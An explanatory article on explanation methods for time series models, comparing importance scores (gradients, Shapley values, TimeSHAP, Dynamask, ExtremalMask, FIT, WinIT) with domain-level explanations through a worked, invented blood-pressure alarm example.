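# Acting on explanations of time series models: importance scores compared with explanations in domain terms

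## What an explanation of a time series model is for

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a patient's blood pressure every hour or the force on a metal press during each stroke. Hospitals, factories and banks use neural networks to classify such recordings or forecast how they will continue. An explanation of a time series model describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular recording. Most explanation methods, including TimeSHAP, Dynamask and WinIT, produce numbers that rate how much each part of the recording mattered. Others give the reason in terms used in the field, such as a named wave of the heartbeat, a fall in pressure or a rule. Which kind is useful depends on what the person receiving the explanation plans to do with it.

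### Inputs, outputs and black boxes

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, write the input to such a model as a matrix with one row for each timestep (a single moment of recording) and one column for each variable. Each entry, such as heart rate at hour 5, is a cell. Thirty variables recorded hourly over two days make 1,440 cells.

A time series model can assign one label to a whole recording ("abnormal heartbeat") or return one number. It can also make a new prediction at every timestep, as a ward monitor does when it updates a patient's risk each hour, or forecast the series' future values. Each explanation is for a particular output, so an hourly forecast for the next 24 hours has, in principle, 24 explanations. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) averages them into one, which keeps the result readable but hides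 which forecast hour depended on which past reading.

A black box is a model whose user cannot see, or cannot make sense of, how it gets from input to output. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural opacity, where people do not understand the computation, from semantic opacity, where the steps of the computation correspond to nothing an expert would name. In the paper's example, an engineer has a model that predicts equipment failure from temperatures. The engineer thinks about overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear, so a printout of the network's internal states would not help them decide whether to stop the machine.

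To explain one prediction, an analyst examines one input and the model's output for it, without changing the trained model, and looks for what in the input accounts for that output. The result explains the model, not the patient or machine the data came from. If the model has learned a false association, a correct explanation will include it.

### An invented alarm

A small example makes the vocabulary concrete. Suppose an alarm reads six hourly blood pressures: 80, 80, 80, 68, 64 and 60 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, the usual unit). It computes a risk index, which is 5 times the difference between the mean of the first three readings and the mean of the last three:

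risk index = 5 × (80 − 64) = 5 × 16 = 80

The alarm sounds when the index is above 50, so it sounds for this patient. The alarm is a teaching example, and its numbers have no medical standing. Anyone can check an explanation of the alarm against its formula, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

Here are two explanations of the same alarm:

- Hour 6 matters most.
- Pressure fell by 16 mmHg; the alarm sounds above a fall of 10.

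The bare score and the statement are both true. A nurse can learn where to look from either, but needs the statement to learn that the alarm responds to a fall, how large this fall was, and that it passed the limit by 6 mmHg.

### Scores, baselines and faithfulness

An importance score is a single number that measures how much a cell, a timestep or a variable mattered to one prediction. Replacing the hour-6 reading of 60 with 80 lowers the index from 80 to 46.7, so hour 6 has a score of 33.3 by this measure. The same substitution gives 26.7 for hour 5 and 20 for hour 4. A saliency map is the grid of scores for all cells of one input, here 0, 0, 0, 20, 26.7, 33.3. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls importance scoring the dominant paradigm in the field. Methods differ a good deal in how they compute the scores, but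 *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that they do not break an explanation down into structured concepts. The map here, for example, does not show that hours 4 to 6 form one decline.

The value of 80 that replaced the missing reading is the baseline, the value a method substitutes for an input it treats as absent. With a baseline of 0, the score for hour 6 becomes −100, because a pressure of zero makes the fall deeper. In images, a black pixel can represent absence, but *Explanation Space* (Rezaei and Liu, 2024) observes that time series have no such obvious blank. Analysts often rescale each series to have a mean of zero, so a zero in a record of electricity use then stands for average consumption, not for an appliance that is switched off. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for heart recordings,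 where the baseline could be a flat line, random noise or a synthetic signal, and adds that this arbitrary choice frequently dominates the explanation.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. "Hour 6 matters most because it is the latest reading" is plausible but unfaithful. The formula gives the last three hours equal weight, and hour 6 ranks highest only because its reading is the lowest.

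An explanation can also be helpful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing in the model's computation.

The usual test of faithfulness is to alter the highest-scoring cells and check whether the output changes more than it does when low-scoring cells are altered. The alarm's map passes this test. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* treats the test as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass it and still misrepresent how the model relates one moment to another.

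A domain-level explanation uses terms that experts in the field already know: a named stretch of the signal, a recognised pattern, a rule, or a specific change, such as "pressure fell by 16 mmHg". De Felice and colleagues contrast "onset of tachycardia" (an abnormally fast heart rate) with "timestep 47", which is of little use to a clinician. An explanation in familiar terms can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, "the alarm sounded because the patient is bleeding" is in clinical language, but the alarm has no information about bleeding.

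### Why a highlighted curve is harder to read than a highlighted picture

Saliency maps came from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a photograph by how strongly a small change in each would alter the score for a class such as "dog", and expected the top pixels to lie on the dog. Anyone can see whether they do. A highlighted stretch of a curve, by contrast, often shows only that the curve is high or low there. People understand a photograph at first sight but are not used to signals drawn as lines (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*), so they need expert knowledge to learn anything from the highlight. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, applied five image and text methods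 to time series. They found that the methods picked out relevant points in many cases, but that the resulting heatmaps were hard to interpret.

Sometimes an explanation is unclear because it is expressed in the wrong units, not because of the reader. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a tiny network by hand to separate slow waves (around 1 cycle per second) from fast ones (around 4). They gave it one filter for low frequencies and one for high, so they knew exactly how it worked. A saliency map over time marked points at regular intervals along each wave, which left it unclear what the network was responding to. A map over frequencies highlighted the 1-cycle component for the slow wave and the 4-cycle component for the fast one. The contrast between the maps is as sharp as it could be because the task depends entirely on frequency. A map over time would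 presumably work well for a model that responds to one sudden spike.

### Four uses

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) accepts that understanding a model can be a goal in itself, but argues that an explanation intended to support decisions should have a definite link to the actions it is meant to enable. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging explanation research by how precisely it specifies an action and whether anyone has tested that action. People act on explanations of time series models in four main ways: they check the model's reasoning, intervene in the world, repair the model or its data, or compare two cases or two models. An explanation that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

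People check a model's output when they have to decide whether to believe it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, give the example of a city that inspects homes for lead. If 5% of all homes have a hazard and 30% of the model's picks do, inspectors who follow the model find hazards at six times the rate of random inspection, but 70% of the picks are still wrong. An inspector who can see the reasons for each pick may be able to rule out some of the wrong ones. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a doctor who checks a model's diagnosis this way, using a short list of symptoms, each weighted for or against it.

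For this use, the explanation has to be faithful, since otherwise the doctor is checking reasoning that the model never used. It also has to use terms that the reader can judge as good or bad grounds for the model's output. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of a system that flags police officers at risk of misconduct, where a senior officer can assess "a high number of investigations in the last 15 years" but not "positive first principal component of arrest data". A threshold or a direction helps with checking but is not always necessary. For example, if the top-scoring cell for an alarm is the patient's bed number, the score alone is enough to discredit the alarm.

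Intervening in the world requires much more. The explanation has to identify something a person can change, and there must be reason to think that changing it will affect the outcome and not just the model's output. In the blood pressure example, a nurse who overwrites the last reading with 80 lowers the index to 46.7 and silences the alarm but does not help the patient. Treatment depends on why the pressure fell, and the alarm contains no information about the cause.

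Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that explanations are "not truly causal" and rely on domain experts to get from an explanation to an intervention. A model may flag a student as unlikely to graduate on time, but bullying, illness and a bad bus connection call for different help, and the factors behind the prediction can at most suggest which of these to look into. In a related case, recourse, the person affected wants a different decision next time, so the change has to be feasible for that person, such as reducing a debt rather than becoming ten years younger. For intervention, an explanation is actionable if its reader can learn from it which change to make and what that change would do.

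A developer who wants to repair a model needs a pointer to a part of the data or the model that they can change, and evidence that the fault recurs across many cases. In a real example from Kraus and colleagues, a network had to detect defective runs of a high-speed metal press from sensor curves. The speed of the press affected the friction and the forces but not the quality of the parts, and in the training data it happened to correlate with the label. Importance scores showed that the network relied on stretches of the curve that vary with speed. An expert marked them, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty on any importance it gave to those stretches.

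Accuracy on test data without the speed clue rose from 0.66 to 0.78 with some of the stretches marked and to 0.82 with all of them marked, though the 0.66 varied widely between training runs. The repair was partial, since a network trained on data free of the problem reached 0.95. Kraus and colleagues stress that an explanation by itself doesn't change the model. Ordinary per-timestep scores were enough here because an expert on presses supplied the meaning of each stretch, and because a training procedure can carry out the instruction "ignore this part of the curve".

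People can use explanations to compare two models or two cases. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an experiment comparing models, originally by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which people see explanations of two models that perform about equally well, one of which has a known bug. The explanations are judged by how often people choose the model without the bug. For either kind of comparison, both explanations have to use the same units, scale and definition of absence.

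Importance scores can fail on each count. If a second patient has pressures of 120, 120, 120, 108, 104 and 100, the fall is again 16 mmHg and the index is again 80. But with the baseline still at 80, the score for hour 6 is −33.3, compared with +33.3 for the first patient. If a second alarm multiplies by 10 instead of 5 and sounds above 100, it sounds for exactly the same patients as the original, but every importance score doubles. The sentence "pressure fell by 16 mmHg; the alarm sounds above a fall of 10" is true for both patients and both alarms, because both alarms respond to the size of the fall. If two networks respond to patterns that no clinician has named, there may be no such sentence to write.

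## How importance scores are computed: gradients, Shapley values, masks and windows

An importance score comes from comparing a model's output for the real input with its output for an altered one. Methods differ in how large a change they make, which cells they change together, what they replace the original values with, and how they convert the resulting changes in output into one number per cell. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main families of methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions, so readers need to know the choices behind a heatmap to interpret it.

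The blood pressure alarm makes these choices easy to see. If x₁ to x₆ are the six hourly readings, its formula can be written as

risk index = 5/3 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − x₅ − x₆)

The patient's readings are again 80, 80, 80, 68, 64 and 60, with an index of 80. Each row below lists six scores in order, from hour 1 to hour 6.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient of the output with respect to a cell is the rate at which the output changes as the cell's value increases slightly. Raising any of the alarm's first three readings by 1 mmHg raises the index by 5/3, and raising any of the last three lowers it by 5/3. The gradients are therefore

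1.7, 1.7, 1.7, −1.7, −1.7, −1.7

These numbers are the same for every patient, including one whose pressure never fell, because they depend only on how the alarm weighs its inputs. A neural network's gradients vary from one input to the next, but they describe only how the output responds to very small changes around each input.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that gradients can mislead wherever the output levels off. Suppose the alarm's display has a maximum of 60 and shows 60 for this patient, and that changing any reading by 1 mmHg leaves it at 60. Every gradient is then zero, even though the fall in pressure is the only reason the display shows anything.

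Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path. The analyst chooses a baseline input b, moves in a straight line from b to the real input x, and computes the gradient at many points on the way. A cell's score is its average gradient times the distance between its baseline and real values:

score of cell i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough to approximate the integral. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

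With a baseline of 80 at every hour, the capped display rises from 0 and reaches its limit three quarters of the way along the path. The gradients have size 5/3 up to that point and are zero after it. Hour 6 therefore scores (60 − 80) × (−5/3) × 3/4 = 25. Hours 4 and 5 score 15 and 20, so the total is 60, which matches the number on the display.

Without the cap, the gradients are the same everywhere on the path, so each score is the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image. This advice doesn't narrow the choice between flat baselines for the alarm, because every flat record has an index of 0, whether it is flat at 80, 70 or 0.

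*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes a series full of zeros as the default in most explanation frameworks. For the alarm it gives

133.3, 133.3, 133.3, −113.3, −106.7, −100

The sum is 80, as it should be. A baseline of zero makes the scores of hours 4 and 5 negative, as with hour 6.

*TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) identifies two further problems with a zero baseline. First, the points along the path are scaled-down copies of the whole series, which may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A tenth of the way from zero, the alarm's record is 8, 8, 8, 6.8, 6.4, 6, which no living patient could produce. Second, scaling preserves the pattern across hours, so the gradients never measure how the model responds when that pattern changes.

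The TIMING method keeps some randomly chosen stretches of the series at their real values while it scales the rest, and averages over many such choices. This doesn't change the scores for the alarm, because the gradients are the same at every point. It can make a difference only for models whose gradients depend on the rest of the series.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is a player's fair share of a joint payoff in cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. Start with every input absent and add them one at a time, noting how much the output changes when input i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

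score of i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In the capped display example, only hours 4, 5 and 6 differ from the baseline of 80, and they can be added in six orders. Hour 4 adds 20 points unless it comes last, when it adds nothing because hours 5 and 6 have already brought the display to 60. It comes last in two of the six orders, so its score, the average over all six orders, is 4/6 × 20 = 13.3. The same procedure gives 20 for hour 5 and 26.7 for hour 6.

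Integrated gradients gave 15, 20 and 25 for the same display and baseline. Both sets of scores sum to 60. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ more, a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the input with value 1, while the Shapley method assigns half to each input. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

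Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores has three desirable properties: the scores account for the whole output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much to every combination of the other inputs. The proof takes v(S) as given and does not specify what "absent" means.

According to Sarpong and Commey, how to fill in absent inputs is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. The analyst can replace an absent input with a background value regardless of the other inputs, or average over the values it is likely to have given the inputs that are present. The two approaches agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose the ward also records pulse, which tends to rise as blood pressure falls, but the alarm ignores it. Pulse scores zero under the first approach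 but gets a positive score under the second, because a high pulse suggests a fall in pressure while the pressure readings are still missing.

The first definition matches what the alarm computes, and the second keeps the altered records realistic. Lundberg and Lee define their scores by the second but, to make them easier to compute, assume that the inputs are independent, which is false for consecutive readings of one patient's blood pressure.

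### TimeSHAP

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *TimeSHAP*, extended this approach to recurrent neural networks, and tried it on a bank's fraud detector. A recurrent network processes a sequence one timestep at a time and carries a running summary forward. Earlier Shapley tools altered only the latest timestep, so the history stored in the summary received no scores. TimeSHAP alters the whole sequence, in four steps:

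1. Build a background series in which each variable stays at its average over the training data.
2. Give each timestep a switch. A timestep that is on keeps its real values, and one that is off takes the background values for all its variables.
3. Run the model on many combinations of switches.
4. Fit the linear formula output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ to the results, where zᵢ is 1 if switch i is on and 0 if it is off. The fitted w₁ to wₘ are the importance scores.

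To score variables, the analyst gives each one a switch that covers its entire history. The alarm has only one variable, so that variable gets the full score of 80.

The fit gives some combinations more weight than others. For m switches, of which k are on, the weight is

(m − 1) / [ C(m, k) × k × (m − k) ]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k switches out of m. The alarm has six switches and 64 combinations. The weight is 1/6 when one or five switches are on, 1/24 for two or four, and 1/36 for three. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights make the fitted scores equal the Shapley values.

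The formula gives an infinite weight when no switches or all six are on, which forces the fit to match the outputs exactly in those two cases. The scores therefore always sum to the real output minus w₀, the output for the background series. Bento and colleagues call w₀ the base score.

Take a background of 70. With all switches off the index is 0. With only hour 6 on, the record is five readings of 70 followed by 60, and the index is 16.7. Turning on hour 1 as well adds another 16.7. Each reading adds the same amount whatever the other switches are, so the linear fit is exact and the scores are

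16.7, 16.7, 16.7, 3.3, 10, 16.7

With a background of 80, they match the earlier scores from replacing one reading at a time:

0, 0, 0, 20, 26.7, 33.3

Both rows sum to 80, so the sum gives no reason to prefer one background over the other. With a background of 80, all of the index comes from the low readings at the end. With a background of 70, the early readings contribute 50 of the 80 points because they are above average, and hours 1 and 6 tie for the highest score. For a plain weighted-sum model like the alarm, integrated gradients and TimeSHAP give exactly the same scores if they use the same baseline.

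Shapley values are hard to compute exactly for long sequences because each extra timestep doubles the number of combinations. A sequence of 20 timesteps already has about a million. Bento and colleagues could sample only 32,000 combinations, although half of the sequences they examined had more than 138 timesteps.

Pruning reduces the number of inputs to score by grouping old timesteps together. The algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a more recent part, treats each part as a single input, and computes their two Shapley values from four combinations. It starts with only the latest timestep in the recent part and moves the split back one timestep at a time. Once the older part's Shapley value falls below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm treats that part as one block from then on.

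For the alarm with a background of 80, the older part scores 46.7 when it covers hours 1 to 5, 20 for hours 1 to 4, and 0 for hours 1 to 3. The algorithm stops there and merges the first three hours, which leaves four inputs and 16 combinations.

On the bank's data, pruning with a tolerance of 0.025 reduced the median length to 14. The standard deviation of the scores over ten repeated runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean, which is still large.

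Pruning can also hide an important timestep, because the algorithm uses only the older part's total. With a background of 86, hours 1 to 3 score −10 each and hour 4 scores +30. The total is zero, so the algorithm merges all four hours and no longer shows hour 4's score separately.

Scoring single cells requires a further shortcut. Bento and colleagues first find the timesteps and variables with high scores, then give individual switches only to the cells where these intersect. The remaining cells share a few group switches. In their example, 60 timesteps and 10 variables make 600 cells. With two relevant timesteps and three relevant variables, 13 switches cover them all: six for single cells, five for the rest of each relevant timestep or variable, one for the pruned past and one for everything else. The shortcut assumes that important cells lie at these intersections, so it can miss two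 strong cells of opposite sign in the same timestep, which cancel in that timestep's total.

Background values can also produce series that never occur in reality. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* shows this with an example of two timesteps, where the second reading is always a fixed multiple of the first. One model uses only the second reading. Another adds a term that measures how far the second reading is from that multiple. The term is zero for every real record, so the two models give the same output on all real records.

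TimeSHAP nevertheless scored the first reading 0 under the first model and 0.11 under the second. Integrated gradients scored it 0 and 0.20. The paper counts the nonzero scores as errors, on the principle that models that agree on all real data should receive the same explanation. This principle suits someone who wants to know what drove an ordinary prediction, but an engineer worried about faulty sensors might want the information it rules out, because a broken sensor can produce readings that depart from the usual pattern.

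### Dynamask

Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar, replaces a reading with a blend of its neighbours, so the altered values stay close to the local level of the series. Its scores form a mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. A cell with a mask value of 1 keeps its real reading, and lower values blur the reading more. One version fades each reading into a moving average:

altered reading = m × x + (1 − m) × μ

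where m is the mask value, x the real reading and μ the average of the readings within a window around it. Another version uses a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which closer readings count for more and the blur widens as m falls. A third averages only over the present and past, for forecasting, where future readings are unavailable.

The algorithm starts with every mask value at 0.5 and adjusts them all, typically over 1,000 rounds, to make the following sum as small as possible:

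error + λ × area term + κ × smoothness term

- The error is the squared difference between the model's outputs for the real and the altered input. For classifiers it is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities.
- The area term sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones, in which the user has fixed the share of ones, called a. This pushes a share a of the cells towards 1 and the rest towards 0.
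- The smoothness term adds up the jumps in the mask from each timestep to the next. It is optional, for users who want connected highlights.

λ and κ are the weights on the second and third terms. λ starts small and typically grows a thousandfold, so the early rounds find the cells that matter and the later ones push the mask towards a clear yes or no for each cell.

Now take the alarm with a three-point moving average, shortened to two points at each end of the record. The averages are 80, 80, 76, 70.7, 64 and 62. Hours 1, 2 and 5 already equal their averages, so blurring them changes nothing. Blurring hour 3 lowers the index by 6.7, hour 4 by 4.4 and hour 6 by 3.3. If the user asks for half of the cells, only one set of three readings preserves the index exactly, and the mask is

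0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1

If the user allows only one cell, Dynamask keeps hour 3, the most important cell here. Its reading is 80, the same as at hours 1 and 2, but the average that would replace it includes the lower reading at hour 4. The mask leaves out hour 5 because its reading of 64 is exactly halfway between the neighbouring readings, 68 and 60. The mask marks the readings that their neighbours cannot replace, which for this patient are the edges of the fall and the end of the record.

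The type of blur matters as much as the baseline does for TimeSHAP. Averaging each reading with the two before it, instead of with one on either side, gives a mask of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The smoothness term can also change the mask. With the original blur, a large enough κ adds hour 5 to make one connected stretch from hour 3 to hour 6, even though blurring hour 5 has no effect on the index.

If the output is whether the alarm sounds, an empty mask reproduces it without highlighting any readings. Blurring all six readings with the original three-point average still leaves an index of 65.6, above the limit of 50.

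Users who don't know what share of cells, a, to ask for can search for the smallest a that keeps the error below a chosen limit. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an extremal mask. They also describe a deletion variant, which looks for the cells whose blurring changes the output most. The two methods can disagree when readings duplicate each other. If either of two readings is enough to maintain a prediction, the original method needs to keep only one, while the deletion variant has to blur both to change the prediction.

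### ExtremalMask

A fixed blur works poorly for repeating patterns. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) gives the example of a series with regular spikes followed by one larger spike. An ordinary spike is probably unimportant, but blurring flattens it, and the unfamiliar shape may shift the model's output enough to make the spike look important. A better replacement would be another ordinary spike from elsewhere in the series.

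Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, trains a small neural network to produce the replacement values along with the mask:

altered reading = m × x + (1 − m) × NN(x)

NN(x) is the output of a bidirectional recurrent network, so it can draw on distant timesteps. Training minimises the sum of all mask values, the sum of the absolute replacement values, and the error in the model's output. Without the second term, the network could copy the original series into the replacements, and an empty mask would appear to fully explain the output. ExtremalMask has no area term, so the user does not choose a share of cells in advance.

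The penalty on replacement values treats zero as uninformative, which brings back the baseline problem. The best mask is close to 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 if the alarm's readings are differences from 80, but it needs all six hours if they are differences from the patient's own mean of 72.

With raw readings in mmHg, the best mask produces an absurd record. It has a value of 0.6 on hour 1 and zero everywhere else, which turns the record into 48, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The index of that record is 5 × (16 − 0) = 80, so the error is zero, and no other mask does noticeably better. Hour 2 or hour 3 would work as well as hour 1. A trained network can supply more realistic replacements than a blur, but the training objective does not require it to.

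### FIT and WinIT

Many models update their prediction at every timestep, which allows a different approach: wait for the prediction to move and look for the reading that moved it. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, introduced a method of this kind called FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. For a variable at time t, the score is

KL(prediction with all data up to t ‖ prediction with all data up to t − 1)
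− KL(prediction with all data up to t ‖ prediction with data up to t − 1 plus this variable at t)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first line measures how much the prediction shifted when the data for time t arrived. The second measures how much of that shift remains unexplained when only the one variable is known. To compute the second line, FIT draws plausible values for the other variables from a generator, a separate model trained on the same kind of data, and averages the resulting predictions.

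A variable that accounts for the whole shift has a score equal to the first term. A score of zero means the variable explains none of the shift, and a negative score means that knowing the variable alone gives a worse approximation than knowing no new data.

With a single variable there are no others to fill in, so the second term is zero and each reading receives the whole shift at its hour. Suppose the alarm shows 0 until it has all six readings and then jumps to 80. Measured in index points, because the alarm produces no probabilities, FIT gives

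0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 80

All the importance goes to the hour when the prediction changed, though pressure dropped most two hours earlier. Leung, Rooke and colleagues designed WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time) to handle such delays (*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, 2021).

WinIT replaces a whole run of readings at once. Let i(a..b) be the size of the change in the prediction at time b when a generator replaces the variable's readings from a through b. The importance of the reading at time a for that prediction is

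i(a..b) − i(a+1..b)

and simply i(b..b) when a and b are the same. The subtraction is there because neighbouring readings share information. Replacing only hour 4 would leave hours 5 and 6 in place, and they would still show that pressure had fallen. WinIT instead compares losing the variable from hour 4 onwards with losing it from hour 5 onwards.

The simplest possible generator carries the last known reading forward. For the index at hour 6, it gives these results:

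- Replacing hour 6 turns 60 into 64 and the index into 73.3, a change of 6.7.
- Replacing hours 5 and 6 gives 68 for both and an index of 60, a change of 20.
- Replacing hours 4 to 6 gives a flat record and an index of 0, a change of 80. Starting the replacement even earlier also gives a change of 80.

Hour 4 therefore scores 80 − 20 = 60, hour 5 scores 20 − 6.7 = 13.3, and hour 6 scores 6.7:

0, 0, 0, 60, 13.3, 6.7

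This order is the reverse of the one TimeSHAP gives with a baseline of 80. Hour 4 comes first because the fall began then, and the later readings add little once the hour 4 reading of 68 is known.

WinIT's generator is a recurrent network that Leung and colleagues train to continue each variable from past values. They draw three continuations and average the model's predictions over them. The scores depend on what the generator predicts. A generator that extends the latest trend in a straight line would predict the 60 at hour 6 exactly, so replacing that reading would change nothing. If the readings at hours 5 and 6 were both replaced, it would continue the drop from 80 to 68 and predict 56 and 44, which would raise the index to 120. The resulting scores would be 0, 0, 0, 40, 40, 0.

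The generator can also produce inconsistent records, because it bases its replacements on data from before time a while the other variables keep their real values afterwards. For example, a record can combine a steady, generated pressure with a real racing pulse. FIT avoids this mismatch at the current timestep because its generator uses the known reading.

When the model makes a prediction at every timestep, each reading has a separate score for each later prediction. WinIT averages these scores over a window of timesteps, ten in the main experiments. For the alarm that shows 0 until hour 6, hour 4 scores 0, 0 and 60 for the predictions at hours 4, 5 and 6, which averages to 20. Hour 5 averages 6.7 and hour 6 stays at 6.7. Hour 4 still ranks first after averaging, but hours 5 and 6 no longer differ.

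If the alarm instead updated every hour, filling in missing hours with the latest reading, its index would be 60, 73.3 and 80 at hours 4, 5 and 6. FIT measured in index points and WinIT with averaging would then both score those hours 60, 13.3 and 6.7.

### The alarm under each method

Jang and colleagues distinguish signed methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, from unsigned ones, which include FIT, WinIT, Dynamask and ExtremalMask. In a signed method, a positive score means that the reading raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. An unsigned method measures only the size of an effect. *TimeSliver* (2026) defines an explanation as having separate positive and negative scores for each timestep.

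Plots of importance scores can hide whether an input supports or opposes the prediction. *CoLaX* (2026) starts from Shapley values, which are signed, but displays them as magnitudes between 0 and 1.

A minus sign doesn't always indicate direction, either. WinIT scores can be negative because the method subtracts one unsigned change from another. If the patient's pressure had recovered to 80 at hour 6, replacing hour 6 alone would change the index by 26.7, and replacing hours 5 and 6 would change it by 13.3. Hour 5 would then score −13.3, although its low reading pushed the index up.

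The table shows the results for the original six readings. The highest score goes to hour 6, hour 4 or the first three hours, depending on the method and its settings. Each result is correct for the question beside it.

| Method and setting | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Question behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 | How fast does the index change per mmHg at this hour? |
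| Integrated gradients or TimeSHAP, baseline 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 26.7 | 33.3 | How many of the 80 points come from this reading's difference from 80 mmHg? |
| Integrated gradients or TimeSHAP, baseline 70 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 16.7 | How many come from its difference from 70 mmHg? |
| Integrated gradients or TimeSHAP, baseline 0 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 133.3 | −113.3 | −106.7 | −100 | How many come from its difference from zero pressure? |
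| Dynamask, three-point average, half of the cells | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Which readings must stay unblurred to keep the index at 80? |
| ExtremalMask, readings as differences from 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Which readings must stay if a network fills in the rest, at a cost for every value other than 80? |
| FIT in index points, index shown only at hour 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | How far did the index move when this reading arrived? |
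| WinIT, last reading carried forward, hour-6 index only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 13.3 | 6.7 | How much more does the index change if readings stop before this hour instead of after it? |

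## What a single score tells a reader and what it leaves out

An importance score measures how much the model's output moved when a method removed an input in a particular way. Readers usually have to look elsewhere to learn in which direction the input moved the output, what value would have been normal, or how close the model was to a different answer. Some of these gaps come from how a method calculates its scores, so a better calculation could close them, but others would remain because one number per cell can't represent the missing information.

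### The exact statement behind a score

TimeSHAP's score of 33.3 for hour 6 of the blood pressure alarm is relative to a baseline, a flat record of 80 mmHg. It means that when the six readings are added to that record one at a time, the hour-6 reading adds 33.3 points to the index, averaged over every possible order.

Because the alarm is a weighted sum, the average equals the effect of changing hour 6 alone. In most models the two differ. On the display with a maximum of 60, hour 6 has a Shapley value of 26.7, but replacing only that reading with 80 lowers the display from 60 to 46.7, a drop of 13.3. Across the six orders of adding hours 4, 5 and 6, hour 6 adds 33.3 points four times and 13.3 points twice, which averages to 26.7. A nurse who used the score to predict the effect of correcting only hour 6 would expect twice the actual drop.

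A mask value of 1 means only that the cell belongs to a set whose real values are enough to keep the output nearly unchanged while the method blurs the other cells. It doesn't measure the size of the cell's effect, so two cells with a value of 1 can have very different effects.

### Direction

Suppose a second patient's pressure rises instead of falling: 80, 80, 80, 92, 96 and 100. The index is −80 and the alarm stays silent. If WinIT carries the last reading forward, its scores are 0, 0, 0, 60, 13.3 and 6.7, the same as for the patient whose pressure fell. Dynamask also produces the same mask for both patients, because both methods are unsigned.

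A plot of the readings would show that one patient's pressure fell and the other's rose, but not which of the two the model treats as a danger. Jang and colleagues object to unsigned scores because users typically want to find the inputs that support a prediction, and unsigned scores don't separate these from the inputs that oppose it.

Whether a cell raises or lowers the output also affects how researchers rank explanation methods. The usual test of faithfulness often removes the highest-scoring cells all at once. If three cells contribute +30, −30 and +5, removing the first two together changes nothing, while removing the third moves the output by 5. A method that wrongly ranks the third cell as most important can therefore score better on this test than one that ranks the cells correctly.

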